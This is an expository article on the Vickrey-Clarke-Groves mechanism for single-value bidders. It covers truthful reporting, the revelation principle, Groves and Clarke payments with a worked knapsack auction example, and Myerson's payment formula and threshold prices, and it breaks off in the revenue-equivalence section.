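# The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism as the unique efficient truthful mechanism for single-value bidders, and as a benchmark for approximate allocation

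## Bidders with one private value each

The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism is a procedure for dividing scarce resources among bidders when each bidder alone knows what the resources are worth to it. It serves the group of bidders with the highest total value and charges each bidder the loss that its presence causes the others. It is named after William Vickrey, who analysed a simple version for one item in 1961, and Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves, who published more general versions in 1971 and 1973. Their work belongs to mechanism design, the branch of economics that looks for rules under which self-interested people will bring about a desired outcome. Before 1970, according to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007), economists generally thought an efficient supply of public goods was impossible because people would not reveal what they were willing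 to pay. Clarke and Groves showed that the right payments could induce people to reveal this.

A seller needs payments to find out which bidder values an item most. Suppose the seller asks every bidder what the item is worth to it and gives the item, free of charge, to whoever names the highest figure. Every bidder should then name the largest number it can think of, so the seller learns nothing. Jason Hartline's *Mechanism Design and Approximation* (2016) uses this example to motivate payments and compares it with a lottery. If one of $n$ bidders values the item at 1 and the rest value it at almost nothing, a lottery produces on average only about $1/n$ of the value available. No mechanism without payments has a better worst-case guarantee.

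In the 1980s the United States government assigned cellular telephone licences by lottery and let the winners resell them. According to Paul Milgrom's *Putting Auction Theory to Work* (2004), thousands applied, many of the winners were speculators with no intention of running a telephone business, and the real operators had to buy the licences from them one by one. This delayed nationwide service.

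### Value, payment and utility

A bidder's value is the most it would pay for the thing on offer, whether that is a painting, a licence or a place for an advertisement. Its utility is the value it receives minus the payment it makes. In symbols, bidder $i$ with value $v_i$ has utility

$$u_i = v_i x_i - p_i,$$

where $x_i$ is 1 if the mechanism serves the bidder and 0 if it does not, and $p_i$ is the payment. A bidder that values an item at 10 and gets it for 7 has a utility of 3. If it pays 2 and gets nothing, its utility is −2.

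Economists call this form of utility quasi-linear. Each unit of money a bidder pays lowers its utility by one unit, so its wealth has no effect on what it would pay for the item. This assumption lets us add values across bidders in units of money, which everything below relies on. It fails for some bidders with limited budgets. A firm that values a licence at 50 million but can raise only 20 million does not fit the formula, because it cannot make a payment of 30 million. Where the outcome is uncertain, the theory also assumes that bidders are risk-neutral, meaning that they care only about average utility.

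The value must also be private, in the sense that learning the other bidders' values might change a bidder's tactics but never the bidder's own value. *Optimal Auction Design* (Myerson, 1981) separates two reasons why a seller may not know what a painting is worth to a bidder. The bidder may enjoy looking at it more than others would, or may have information about whether it is an old master or a copy. In the second case, learning of a rival's low estimate would give the bidder good reason to lower its own. The setting here has only the first kind of uncertainty.

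### Truthful reports and willing bidders

A direct mechanism is a rule that takes a reported value from each bidder and returns an allocation (who wins) and payments (who pays what). Nothing obliges the reports to be honest. The mechanism is truthful, or dominant-strategy incentive compatible, if reporting the true value is best for each bidder whatever the others report. Write $b_{-i}$ for the reports of everyone except bidder $i$. The condition is that, for every true value $v_i$, every alternative report $z$ and every $b_{-i}$,

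$$v_i\,x_i(v_i, b_{-i}) - p_i(v_i, b_{-i}) \;\ge\; v_i\,x_i(z, b_{-i}) - p_i(z, b_{-i}).$$

Both sides multiply $x_i$ by the true value $v_i$, because a false bid can change the allocation and payment but not what winning is worth to the bidder.

Vickrey's second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, meets this condition. Each bidder faces a price, the highest rival bid, that its own bid cannot change. An honest bid wins whenever that price is below the bidder's value and loses whenever it is above. Bidding higher could only add wins at a loss, and bidding lower could only lose profitable wins. The first-price auction, in which the winner pays its own bid, does not meet the condition. An honest winner pays its full value and gains nothing, so every bidder bids below its value.

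How far a bidder should shade depends on what the others are likely to do, which motivates a weaker notion of truthfulness. A mechanism is Bayesian incentive compatible if reporting the true value is best on average, given beliefs about the others' values, when the others report truthfully. For example, suppose two bidders have independent values drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and the higher report wins and pays half of itself. If the rival reports truthfully, a report of $z$ wins with probability $z$, so a bidder with value $v$ has an expected payoff of $z(v - z/2)$, which is largest at the truthful report $z = v$.

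However, honest reporting is optimal under this payment rule only for one particular set of beliefs about one particular number of rivals. A bidder with value 0.8 that knew its rival had reported 0.2 would rather report 0.21 than 0.8, so the mechanism is not truthful in the dominant-strategy sense. With a third bidder of the same kind, honesty is not optimal even on average, because a report of $z$ now wins with probability $z^2$ and a bidder with value 0.6 does best by reporting 0.8.

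Hartline prefers the dominant-strategy notion wherever it is available because a bidder needs to know only its own value. There is some evidence that people depart from the subtler calculation a first-price auction requires. Hartline gave 21 students values between 0 and 4, paired them in first-price auctions for real money, and found that they tended to bid more than the half of their value that theory prescribes. A single class is a small sample, but Hartline notes the same tendency in economic experiments generally.

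Bidders must also be willing to take part. A mechanism is individually rational if no truthful bidder expects to end up worse off than by staying out. A bidder that stays out wins nothing and pays nothing, so Myerson wrote the condition as expected utility never falling below zero. A bidder can still lose money in a mechanism that meets this condition. In an all-pay auction, for example, every bidder pays its bid, win or lose, so a bidder may expect to gain by entering and still end up with a loss. The second-price auction satisfies a stronger condition, since a truthful bidder never loses money there, whatever the others do.

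### Welfare, and what the seller can allocate

Welfare is the total value of the bidders the mechanism serves, $\sum_i v_i x_i$. Payments do not appear in it, because the seller receives whatever a bidder pays. If the highest value is 10 and the second-highest is 7, a second-price auction leaves the winner with 3 and the seller with 7, which add up to the winner's value of 10. An allocation is efficient if no feasible allocation has higher welfare. (Hartline avoids the word "efficient" because it can also refer to computing speed.) When Congress replaced the licence lotteries with auctions in 1993, the statute called for "efficient" use of the radio spectrum, and Milgrom recalls that Vice President Al Gore explained the word as "putting licenses into the hands of those who value them the most".

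In a single-dimensional environment, each bidder's private information is one number, its value for receiving the service, and everyone knows which groups of bidders the seller can serve together. The simplest case is a single item, where the seller can serve at most one bidder and the efficient choice is the bidder with the highest value. With $k$ identical units and at most one per bidder, the seller can serve any $k$ bidders, and the efficient choice is the $k$ bidders with the highest values.

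The third case, the knapsack auction, is less simple. Each bidder has an object of publicly known size $c_i$ and a private value for winning, and the winners' objects must fit within the seller's fixed capacity $C$: $\sum_i c_i x_i \le C$. The motivating example in Aggarwal and Hartline's *Knapsack Auctions* is internet advertising, where the capacity is the number of times a web page will appear in a day and an advertiser's size is the number of showings it typically needs to get one click. If all the sizes are equal, the problem reduces to selling identical units. If the values were public too, it would be the ordinary knapsack problem of computer science, which is to choose the set of objects with the highest total value that fits.

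With unequal sizes, the highest bidder can lose in an efficient allocation. Consider a capacity of 10 and three bidders:

| Bidder | Size | Value | Value per unit of size |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 9 | 1.5 |
| B | 5 | 7 | 1.4 |
| C | 5 | 6 | 1.2 |

The efficient allocation leaves A out, even though A has the highest value and the highest value for its size. A fits with neither of the others, so serving A yields only 9, while B and C together fill the space exactly and yield 13. Anyone can check the combinations of three bidders by hand, but finding the efficient allocation among thousands can take a great deal of computing, which is one reason sellers settle for rules that are only approximately efficient.

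The definition depends on sizes being public. If a bidder could also misstate its size, it would hold two private numbers, and the seller could not be sure which groups of bidders fit.

Many real bidders have far more than two private values. Milgrom reports that in the first big American auctions of licences for mobile services, long-distance companies such as MCI and Sprint wanted national coverage, existing wireless firms wanted to fill gaps in their networks, and newcomers such as Pacific Bell wanted large regional markets. The value of a licence to such a firm depends on which others it wins. A bidder with one value can only report it too high or too low, but a bidder with a separate value for every bundle that can be formed from ten licences has 1,023 numbers to report and can misreport them in any combination.

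A bidder can have a single private value even when it could win many different bundles. *Single-Parameter Combinatorial Auctions with Partially Public Valuations* (Goel, Karande and Wang, 2010) studies advertisers that buy sets of television or radio slots. The number of different viewers a set $S$ of slots reaches, $f(S)$, is public, but only the advertiser knows its value per viewer, $v_i$. Its value for the set is $v_i f(S)$. There may be thousands of possible sets, but the setting is still single-dimensional because each advertiser has only one private number, and the number of viewers reached replaces the yes-or-no outcome of winning.

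### Why direct mechanisms are enough

Sellers use ascending auctions, sealed tenders, posted prices and procedures with many rounds, and there is no limit to how complicated a procedure can be. With the revelation principle, one can prove that an outcome is impossible under every procedure without examining each one. The principle states that for any equilibrium (a set of strategies from which no bidder gains by departing alone) of any mechanism, there is a direct mechanism that produces the same outcomes and in which honest reporting is an equilibrium.

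The proof constructs a new mechanism from the original one and the strategies bidders follow in equilibrium. A bidder's strategy specifies the bid or other message it sends for each value it might have. The new mechanism asks each bidder to report a value, works out the message that bidder would have sent with that value, and applies the original rules to the messages. If all bidders report honestly, the outcome is the same as in the original equilibrium. A bidder that reports a false value is in effect playing the original game as though it had that value, and it cannot gain from this because the strategies were in equilibrium. As Myerson put it, a bidder that could gain by lying to the seller in the new mechanism could have gained by "lying to himself" in the old one.

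The half-price rule above came from this construction. In a first-price auction between two bidders with values spread evenly between 0 and 1, each bids half its value in equilibrium. If the mechanism halves the bids instead, honest bidding becomes optimal. In the same way, the second-price auction is the direct version of the ascending auction, in which sensible bidders drop out when the price reaches their value and the winner pays the price at which the last rival dropped out.

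The revelation principle holds for both notions of incentive compatibility. Any mechanism with an equilibrium in dominant strategies has an equivalent truthful direct mechanism, and any mechanism with a Bayesian equilibrium has an equivalent direct mechanism that is Bayesian incentive compatible. So if no truthful direct mechanism allocates efficiently with a certain set of payments, no auction with dominant strategies does either, whatever its format.

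The Royal Swedish Academy's survey points out that the revelation principle does not address multiple equilibria, so the truthful equilibrium may exist alongside worse ones. For example, in a second-price auction with two bidders whose values are at most 1, it is an equilibrium for one always to bid 1 and the other always to bid 0, though the item may go to the bidder who values it less. There is good reason not to expect this equilibrium, because bidding truthfully is never worse for the second bidder than bidding 0. Hartline adds that the principle's construction fails when bidders learn their values only over time, or when the designer does not know the beliefs behind the equilibrium strategies and so cannot simulate them. The second problem does not arise with dominant strategies, which do not depend on beliefs.

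### An efficient seller may earn little

An auction is efficient if the item goes to the bidder who values it most, even if the seller collects little revenue. For example, if one bidder values a painting at 100 and the only other bidder values it at 1, the second-price auction sells it to the first bidder for 1.

The gap also appears in ordinary cases. *Optimal Mechanisms* (Hartline, 2013) gives an example with two bidders whose values are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. The second-price auction earns the lower value, which averages 1/3. Suppose the seller instead refuses any bid below a reserve price of 1/2. With probability 1/4 both values fall below the reserve and the seller earns nothing. With probability 1/2 exactly one value exceeds it, and the winner pays 1/2. With probability 1/4 both exceed it, and the winner pays the lower value, which averages 2/3. The reserve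 raises average revenue to 5/12, but the seller sometimes keeps an item that a bidder wanted to buy.

The reserve raises revenue but lowers welfare. Without it, welfare averages 2/3, the expected value of the higher bidder. The reserve prevents a sale in a quarter of cases, when the higher value averages 1/3, so it lowers average welfare by 1/12. The seller gains the same amount, so the bidders together lose 1/6. Besides withholding the item, a seller who wants to maximize revenue may sell it to someone other than the highest bidder. Myerson found that this is sometimes optimal when the seller has different beliefs about different bidders' values.

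The two aims also differ in how much the seller must know. A reserve of 1/2 maximises revenue for these particular beliefs about values, but would be wrong for others. A seller that wants efficiency can use the same mechanism whatever the distribution of values, and Hartline notes that welfare is unusual among economic objectives in this respect.

We still need to find which payments make an efficient allocation rule truthful when each bidder has one private value, and what those payments imply about inefficient rules, such as a reserve price or a quick but imperfect way of filling a knapsack.

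## How the VCG mechanism allocates and charges

The VCG mechanism sets a bidder's payment by comparing two totals: the value the other bidders could get if this bidder were not served, and the value they get when it is. A small knapsack auction, to which later sections return, shows the arithmetic. The seller has a capacity of 2 and faces three bidders:

| Bidder | Size | Value |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 6 |
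| B | 1 | 5 |
| C | 2 | 9 |

A and B fit together, but C needs the whole capacity. The seller proceeds as follows.

1. Each bidder reports a value. The sizes are already public.
2. The seller finds the feasible set of bidders with the highest total reported value and serves it.
3. For each winner, the seller works out the highest total the other bidders could reach if that winner were not served. Call this $W_0$.
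4. The seller subtracts $W_1$, the total value the others get alongside the winner, and charges the winner $W_0 - W_1$. Losers pay nothing.

Suppose all three report honestly. The seller can serve A and B for a total value of 11 or C alone for 9, so A and B win. If A were not served, the best choice would be C, worth 9, because B alone is worth 5. With A served, B is the only other bidder that fits. So for A, $W_0 = 9$ and $W_1 = 5$, and A pays $9 - 5 = 4$. For B, $W_0$ is again 9 and $W_1$ is A's value of 6, so B pays $9 - 6 = 3$.

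A and B take up the same space but pay different prices. Together they must match C's value of 9. B's value of 5 leaves 4 for A to pay, and A's value of 6 leaves 3 for B. The seller collects 7, less than the 9 that C would have paid for the whole capacity. A later section examines this weakness.

### The price is the lowest winning report

A's price of 4 is also its threshold price, the lowest report at which it wins. If the reports of B and C stay fixed and A reports $z$, serving A and B is worth $z + 5$ and serving C is worth 9, so A wins exactly when $z$ is at least 4 (if the seller breaks the tie at 4 in A's favour). A pays 4 whenever it wins, so with a value of 6 it gains 2 by reporting 4, 6 or 600, and gains nothing by reporting 3. If A's value were 3, it would lose by reporting honestly, while a report of 6 would win at a price of 4 and leave A worse off by 1.

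The same holds for any bidder $i$. The best allocation that includes the bidder has a total of $b_i + W_1$, where $b_i$ is its report, and the best allocation that leaves it out has a total of $W_0$. The bidder therefore wins when

$$b_i \ge W_0 - W_1,$$

and the right-hand side is the VCG price. Both $W_0$ and $W_1$ depend only on the other bidders' reports. For C, $W_0 = 11$ and $W_1 = 0$, so C would have to report at least 11 to win, and would then pay 11 for something worth 9 to it.

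### The one-item case

Selling a single item is the case with capacity 1 and bidders of size 1. *The Lovely but Lonely Vickrey Auction* (Ausubel and Milgrom, 2004) gives an example in which the winner bids 10 and the highest losing bid is 8. Without the winner, the item would go to the bidder at 8, so $W_0 = 8$. When the winner is served, the others get nothing, so $W_1 = 0$. The winner pays $W_0 - W_1 = 8$, the same price as in Vickrey's second-price auction.

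When several identical units are sold and each bidder can win at most one, every winner pays the highest rejected bid. If there are two units and the reports are 10, 8 and 7, then $W_0 = 8 + 7$ and $W_1 = 8$ for the bidder who reports 10, and $W_0 = 10 + 7$ and $W_1 = 10$ for the bidder who reports 8. Both pay the difference, 7. Vickrey, in *Counterspeculation, Auctions, and Competitive Sealed Tenders* (1961), recommended this price for selling identical lots such as bonds. He explained that charging everyone the lowest accepted bid would not quite work, because the bidder who made that bid could still affect the price.

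Vickrey also considered charging the winner of a single item the third-highest bid. The winner still could not change the price, but honest bidding would no longer be best. Suppose a bidder values the item at 7 and its rivals bid 8 and 5. An honest bid loses, but a bid of 9 wins at a price of 5, for a gain of 2. Vickrey concluded that bidders would bid somewhat above their values and would again have to guess what the others were doing. For honest bidding to be best, the price must therefore be outside the winner's control and equal the threshold at which the bidder starts to win.

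Since other people's bids set the price, a winner has to trust the seller to report them honestly. If the seller in the running example pretended that C had reported 10, A's price would rise to 5 and B's to 4. To prevent this kind of cheating in the second-price auction, Vickrey proposed that the seller show the winner the second-highest bid, and that a trustworthy third party collect and certify all the bids so that no one could add a late bid just below the highest.

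### What Clarke and Groves added

Vickrey's 1961 paper also covered bidders that want several units of the same good. In Ausubel and Milgrom's version of this auction, a bidder that wins two units pays the sum of the two highest rejected bids by its competitors. If those are 12 and 11, it pays 23. Ausubel and Milgrom write that Vickrey's discovery was largely ignored for a decade.

Clarke's *Multipart Pricing of Public Goods* (1971) deals with goods that people share, such as street lighting. Each person has a reason to understate what such a good is worth to them and let the others pay for it. Clarke's scheme first assigns everyone a share of the cost that doesn't depend on what they report. In a simplified example, three residents consider a lamp that costs 30, and each is assigned a share of 10. They report values of 25, 5 and 4, which add up to 34. This is more than the lamp costs, so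 they build it.

Under Clarke's rule, each person's charge depends on whether the decision would change if that person's report were replaced with the assigned share. Replacing the report of 5 or 4 would not change it, so those two residents pay 10 each. Replacing the report of 25 would change it, because 10, 5 and 4 add up to only 19. This resident pays 21, the part of the cost that the other two values do not cover. The extra 11 above the assigned share equals the other two residents' loss, since together they pay 20 for a lamp worth 9 to them. The resident who reported 25 could avoid the extra charge only by giving up the lamp, which is worth more than 21 to them.

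In *Incentives in Teams*, Groves (1973) considered a company whose head allocates a scarce resource among subunits. Only each subunit's manager knows how productively it could use the resource, and a manager who cares only about the subunit's own profit may gain by sending the head false information. Groves proposed adding a payment equal to the profit the head expects all the other subunits to make, minus a fixed charge, which he compared to the price of a franchise. Each manager's total reward then rises and falls with the profit of the whole company.

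Groves proved that honest messages form an equilibrium in this company. In the auctions considered here, the same kind of payment gives the stronger result that honesty is best for each bidder whatever the others report.

### Why honest reporting is best

Groves's idea translates directly into a payment rule for bidders. Let the seller choose the allocation $x(b)$ with the highest total reported value, and let bidder $i$ pay

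$$p_i(b) = h_i(b_{-i}) - \sum_{j \ne i} b_j\, x_j(b).$$

The sum is the total value the other bidders report for what they receive. The term $h_i$ can be any function of the other bidders' reports, $b_{-i}$, but cannot depend on bidder $i$'s own report. A mechanism that allocates and charges in this way is a Groves mechanism.

Subtracting this payment from the value the bidder receives gives its utility:

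$$u_i = \Big( v_i\, x_i(b) + \sum_{j \ne i} b_j\, x_j(b) \Big) - h_i(b_{-i}).$$

The expression in brackets is the total value of the allocation, calculated from bidder $i$'s true value and the other bidders' reported values. Since bidder $i$ cannot change $h_i$, it does best when this total is as large as possible.

The seller chooses the feasible allocation that maximises $b_i x_i + \sum_{j \ne i} b_j x_j$. Bidder $i$'s utility is $v_i x_i + \sum_{j \ne i} b_j x_j$ minus a term that does not depend on its report. If the bidder reports $b_i = v_i$, the seller's choice maximises this utility over all feasible allocations. A false report can change only which feasible allocation the seller picks, so it cannot make the bidder better off. Honest reporting is therefore a dominant strategy.

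In the running example, A's utility under VCG is the total value of the allocation minus 9. This is 11 − 9 = 2 if A and B win, and 9 − 9 = 0 if C wins. A therefore prefers the allocation with the higher total, and an honest report leads the seller to choose it.

A bidder does best by reporting its true value even if the others lie. If C's true value were 2 and it reported 9, A would still do best by reporting 6. The argument also applies to bidders with more than one private value, and Ausubel and Milgrom use it for bidders with a separate value for every package of goods. In *Introduction to Mechanism Design (for Computer Scientists)*, Nisan proves that the second-price auction is truthful by taking a winner and a loser in turn and checking each possible misreport. The argument above replaces those cases with one comparison.

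The proof holds the other bidders' reports fixed, so it does not rule out collusion at the seller's expense. If A and B both report 9, each faces $W_0 = 9$ and $W_1 = 9$, and both win and pay nothing. If only A exaggerates, B's price falls but A's stays at 4, so A gains only if B exaggerates too. Vickrey likewise noted that his argument for honest bidding in the second-price auction assumes that bidders do not collude.

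### Choosing the free term

Because $h_i$ doesn't affect what a bidder should report, the seller can choose it for other reasons. Here are the payments in the running example under four choices of $h_i$, all with honest reports. A negative payment means the seller pays the bidder.

| Free term $h_i$ | A pays | B pays | C pays | Seller collects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −5 | −6 | −11 | −22 |
| 10 | 5 | 4 | −1 | 8 |
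| 12 | 7 | 6 | 1 | 14 |
| $W_0$ | 4 | 3 | 0 | 7 |

With $h_i = 0$, the seller gives away the capacity and also pays the bidders 22 in total. Each bidder's utility is 11, the full value of the allocation. A fixed charge of 12 brings in the most money, but it leaves every bidder worse off by 1, including C, which pays 1 and gets nothing. Bidders would stay away if they could. A charge of 10 leaves everyone with a gain of 1, but this result depends on the bidders' values. If A's value were 3, C would win, the total value would be 9, and all three bidders would lose 1.

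The last row uses the term that comes from Clarke's scheme, which makes the payment

$$p_i = W_0 - \sum_{j \ne i} b_j\, x_j(b).$$

The payment adjusts to the other bidders' reports, so the seller does not need to guess a suitable fixed charge. When bidder $i$ loses, the chosen allocation is also the best one without that bidder, so the others' total is $W_0$ and the payment is $W_0 - W_0 = 0$. The seller therefore has to repeat the calculation only for the winners.

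When bidder $i$ wins, the others' total is $W_1$ and the bidder pays $W_0 - W_1$. The seller served the bidder because doing so gave at least as high a total as leaving it out, so $b_i + W_1 \ge W_0$. The payment therefore never exceeds the winner's report, and a truthful winner never loses money. The payment is also never negative, because removing a winner only frees capacity and the others can keep what they had, so $W_0 \ge W_1$.

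Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham's slides, *Vickrey-Clarke-Groves Mechanisms*, describe a third possibility, in which a participant whose presence makes the others better off receives money under the Clarke term. This does not occur in these auctions, because a bidder only takes up space and so cannot make the others better off.

Writers use the name VCG in two ways. Nisan and Ronen (2007), in *Computationally Feasible VCG Mechanisms*, apply it to every mechanism with a free term. They count payments as money handed to the bidder, so their signs are the opposite of those above. Jackson and colleagues note that the name has more recently come to refer to the mechanism with the Clarke term, the meaning used here. Some economists call this mechanism pivotal, because a participant pays only if its presence changes the outcome for the others. A later section proves that an efficient truthful mechanism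 for single-value bidders must belong to the wider family, the Groves mechanisms.

The guarantee that nobody loses money depends on the setting as well as on the Clarke term. A losing bidder in an auction gets nothing and pays nothing, so the other bidders' choices cannot leave it worse off than if it had stayed away. In the street lamp example, the resident who values the lamp at 5 pays 10 as a share of the cost if the residents decide to build it. That resident loses 5, even though honest reporting is still the best strategy.

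## How the allocation rule determines the payments

In the knapsack auction above, A's VCG price of 4 is also the lowest report at which A wins. More generally, in every truthful mechanism for single-value bidders, even one that allocates inefficiently, the allocation rule determines the payments. Once the rule specifies what each bidder gets at every combination of reports, each bidder's payment is fixed up to a term that does not depend on that bidder's own report.

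With the other bidders' reports fixed, let $x(v)$ be what one bidder receives when it reports $v$, and let $p(v)$ be what it pays. The allocation $x(v)$ can be 0 or 1, a probability of winning, or an amount, such as the number of viewers an advertiser reaches.

### Two inequalities

Take two possible values, $v'$ and a higher one, $v$. A bidder with value $v$ must not gain by reporting $v'$:

$$v\,x(v) - p(v) \;\ge\; v\,x(v') - p(v').$$

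A bidder with value $v'$ must not gain by reporting $v$:

$$v'\,x(v') - p(v') \;\ge\; v'\,x(v) - p(v).$$

Solving each for the difference between the two payments gives

$$v'\,\big(x(v) - x(v')\big) \;\le\; p(v) - p(v') \;\le\; v\,\big(x(v) - x(v')\big).$$

If the higher report brings a larger allocation, the extra charge must be low enough that a bidder with the higher value $v$ will pay it and high enough that a bidder with the lower value $v'$ will not.

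The lower bound cannot exceed the upper bound, so $(v - v')(x(v) - x(v'))$ must be at least zero. Since $v > v'$, this means $x(v) \ge x(v')$. A truthful mechanism therefore needs a monotone allocation rule, in which a higher report never reduces what a bidder receives.

If a seller gives an item to the second-highest of three bidders, no payments can make truthful reporting optimal for every bidder. Against rivals who report 3 and 8, a bidder wins with a report of 5 and loses with a report of 9. To stop a bidder with value 9 from reporting 5, the seller must charge at least 9 more for winning than for losing. But then a bidder with value 5 would report 9, giving up an item worth 5 to save at least 9.

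Reasonable procedures can fail in the same way. In *Truthful Mechanisms for One-Parameter Agents*, Archer and Tardos (2001) studied machines that each privately know their speed, and so their cost per unit of work. Payments can make a scheduling method truthful only if a machine never receives more work by reporting a higher cost. Suppose there are two machines of almost equal speed and three jobs of sizes 2, 1.1 and 1.1. A common method takes the jobs in order and gives each to the machine that would finish it sooner. The faster machine gets the job of size 2, and the slower one gets the other two, which total 2.2. The faster machine could therefore get more work by claiming to be slower than the other, so no payments make this method truthful.

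### The payment formula

The inequalities become easier to use when we write them in terms of the bidder's utility from honest reporting, $u(v) = v\,x(v) - p(v)$:

$$(v - v')\,x(v') \;\le\; u(v) - u(v') \;\le\; (v - v')\,x(v).$$

A bidder with value $v > v'$ could report $v'$ and receive $x(v')$, which is worth $(v - v')\,x(v')$ more to it than to a bidder whose value is $v'$. Truthful reporting must therefore leave the higher-value bidder better off than the lower-value bidder by at least that amount.

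Now divide the range from 0 to $v$ into small steps of width $\delta$, apply the inequalities to each step and add them up. The total gain in utility, $u(v) - u(0)$, lies between two sums. One multiplies each step's width by the allocation at the bottom of the step, and the other uses the allocation at the top. Because $x$ is monotone, the sums differ by exactly $\delta\,(x(v) - x(0))$, which shrinks to zero as the steps get narrower. Both sums approach the area under $x$:

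$$u(v) = u(0) + \int_0^v x(s)\,ds.$$

For example, suppose a report of $s$ between 0 and 1 wins with probability $s$, and the bidder's value is 0.8. With four steps of 0.2, the gain in utility lies between 0.24 and 0.40. With eight steps of 0.1, it lies between 0.28 and 0.36. As the steps shrink, both bounds approach 0.32, the area under the graph of the winning probability from 0 to 0.8.

A bidder with value 0 has a utility of $-p(0)$. Substituting this and the definition of $u(v)$ gives the payment formula:

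$$p(v) = v\,x(v) - \int_0^v x(s)\,ds + p(0).$$

The term $p(0)$ may depend on the other bidders' reports but not on the bidder's own. It must be zero if we require both that honest bidders never lose money, which rules out positive values, and that the seller never pays a bidder, which rules out negative values.

When the allocation rises in steps, the bidder pays a separate price for each step. Suppose an advertiser reaches no viewers if it reports less than 2 per viewer, 10 viewers if it reports between 2 and 5, and 30 viewers if it reports more than 5. If it values each viewer at 6 and reports that value, it gets 30 viewers, worth 180 to it. The area under the allocation curve up to 6 is $3 \times 10 + 1 \times 30 = 60$, so it pays $180 - 60 = 120$. It pays 2 each for the first 10 viewers and 5 each for the other 20, because those are the lowest reports at which it could have reached them.

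Myerson proved the result for the sale of a single item, and Archer and Tardos extended it to any agent with one private number. Wilkens and Sivan (2012) attribute the result the same way in *Single-Call Mechanisms*.

Some derivations work with payments instead of utility, dividing the payment inequalities by $v - v'$ and letting the gap shrink to get $p'(v) = v\,x'(v)$. Apt and Heering (2022), in *Characterization of Incentive Compatible Single-Parameter Mechanisms Revisited*, point out that this can fail when the allocation jumps. If a bidder loses below 1/2 and wins above it, the slope $x'$ is zero everywhere except at the jump, where it does not exist. Integrating $v\,x'(v)$ then gives a price of 0, though the correct price is 1/2. Apt and Heering also found that Archer and Tardos had only sketched their proof that no other payments work when the allocation is not smooth, and supplied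 a full proof. Myerson's argument avoids the problem by using utility, because the area under a monotone function is well defined however many jumps it has.

The formula for utility is a case of the envelope theorem, which describes how the best payoff a person can get changes with circumstances. If a bidder's value rises slightly, each unit it receives is worth slightly more. A small change in its report would add almost nothing, because its old report was already the best one. Utility therefore rises at the rate $x(v)$.

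Textbook versions of the theorem assume that the set of possible choices has a convenient mathematical structure. Milgrom and Segal (2002), in *Envelope Theorems for Arbitrary Choice Sets*, proved that the formula holds without this assumption. The main remaining condition is that the payoff from each fixed choice must vary smoothly, and not too fast, with the person's circumstances. In an auction, the payoff from a fixed report $z$ changes at the constant rate $x(z)$ as the bidder's value changes, so the condition holds if the amount a bidder can receive is bounded. The added generality matters for auctions because, as Sinander (2019) notes in *The converse envelope theorem*, the textbook assumptions would rule out Myerson's revenue-maximising auction, in which the allocation jumps.

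### The threshold price

If the mechanism either serves a bidder or does not, a monotone allocation can change only once as the report rises, from 0 to 1. Call the report at which it changes $\theta$. For a winner with value $v$, the area under the allocation is $v - \theta$, so with $p(0) = 0$ the formula gives

$$p(v) = v - (v - \theta) = \theta.$$

A loser has zero area under its allocation curve up to its report, and it pays nothing. In the running example, A wins with any report of at least 4, so with a value of 6 it pays $6 - (6 - 4) = 4$.

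A tie can leave A with no lowest winning report. If the seller broke the tie at 4 against A, A would win with any report above 4 but not with 4 itself. Akbarpour, Kominers and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Mechanism Design with Investment*, therefore define the threshold price as the infimum of the winning values, the largest number that none of them falls below. Here it is 4 however the seller breaks the tie.

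The threshold price can differ from the next-highest bid. Suppose a seller with no use for a painting believes that bidder 1's value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and bidder 2's anything from 0 to 200. Under Myerson's revenue-maximising rule, the seller doubles each report, subtracts the bidder's upper limit, and sells to the bidder with the higher result, provided it is above zero. If the bidders report 80 and 120, the results are 60 and 40, so bidder 1 wins with the lower report. Any report above 70 would have won, so bidder 1 pays 70. If the seller is wrong about the range of values, it may earn less, but the bidders still do best by reporting their true values, because each one's price depends only on the rule and the rival's report.

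### Every monotone rule has truthful payments

A truthful mechanism must have a monotone allocation rule and must charge according to the formula. Conversely, if an allocation rule is monotone, charging by the formula makes the mechanism truthful.

Suppose a bidder with value $v$ considers reporting $z$. Under the formula, its utility from this report is $(v - z)\,x(z) + \int_0^z x(s)\,ds - p(0)$. Subtracting this from its utility from honest reporting leaves

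$$\int_z^v x(s)\,ds - (v - z)\,x(z).$$

If $z$ is below $v$, then $x(s)$ is at least $x(z)$ for every $s$ from $z$ to $v$, so the integral is at least $(v - z)\,x(z)$ and the difference is not negative. If $z$ is above $v$, the difference equals $(z - v)\,x(z) - \int_v^z x(s)\,ds$, which is also not negative because $x(s)$ is at most $x(z)$ for every $s$ from $v$ to $z$. The bidder therefore cannot gain from any false report.

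The formula makes a rule truthful only if the rule is monotone. Suppose a seller serves a bidder only if it reports less than 4. Under the formula, a bidder that is served pays 0, and the seller pays 4 to a bidder that is not. A bidder with value 6 would receive 4 by reporting honestly, but could get something worth 6 for free by reporting 3.

Sinander traces the result that every increasing allocation has suitable payments to work by Spence in 1974 and Mirrlees in 1976, and extends it to cases where utility is not quasi-linear. The extension mainly requires that people with higher values are willing to pay more for a larger allocation. The payments generally differ from those in the formula above, which assumes that each unit of money paid lowers utility by one unit.

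Archer and Tardos stated their version for procurement, where a buyer pays contractors with private costs. If a contractor that reports a cost of $c$ per unit gets $w(c)$ units of work, $w$ must fall or stay level as $c$ rises. The payment that leaves no honest contractor with a loss is

$$c\,w(c) + \int_c^\infty w(s)\,ds.$$

If two contractors have costs of 3 and 5 and the cheaper one gets the job, it receives $3 + (5 - 3) = 5$, the rival's bid, where $5 - 3$ is the area. Archer and Tardos proved that truthful payments that protect contractors from losses exist only if this area is finite for every contractor. The area is infinite if there is only one contractor and it gets the job whatever cost it reports. Its payment then can't depend on its report, and no fixed payment covers every cost it might have.

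### Revenue equivalence

The payment formula also has a version for mechanisms that are truthful only on average. Let $\bar{x}(v)$ be the bidder's average allocation when it reports $v$ and the others report their true values, and let $\bar{p}(v)$ be its average payment. Bayesian incentive compatibility gives the same two inequalities with these averages in place of $x$ and $p$, so the same steps lead to

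$$\bar{p}(v) = v\,\bar{x}(v) - \int_0^v \bar{x}(s)\,ds + \bar{p}(0).$$

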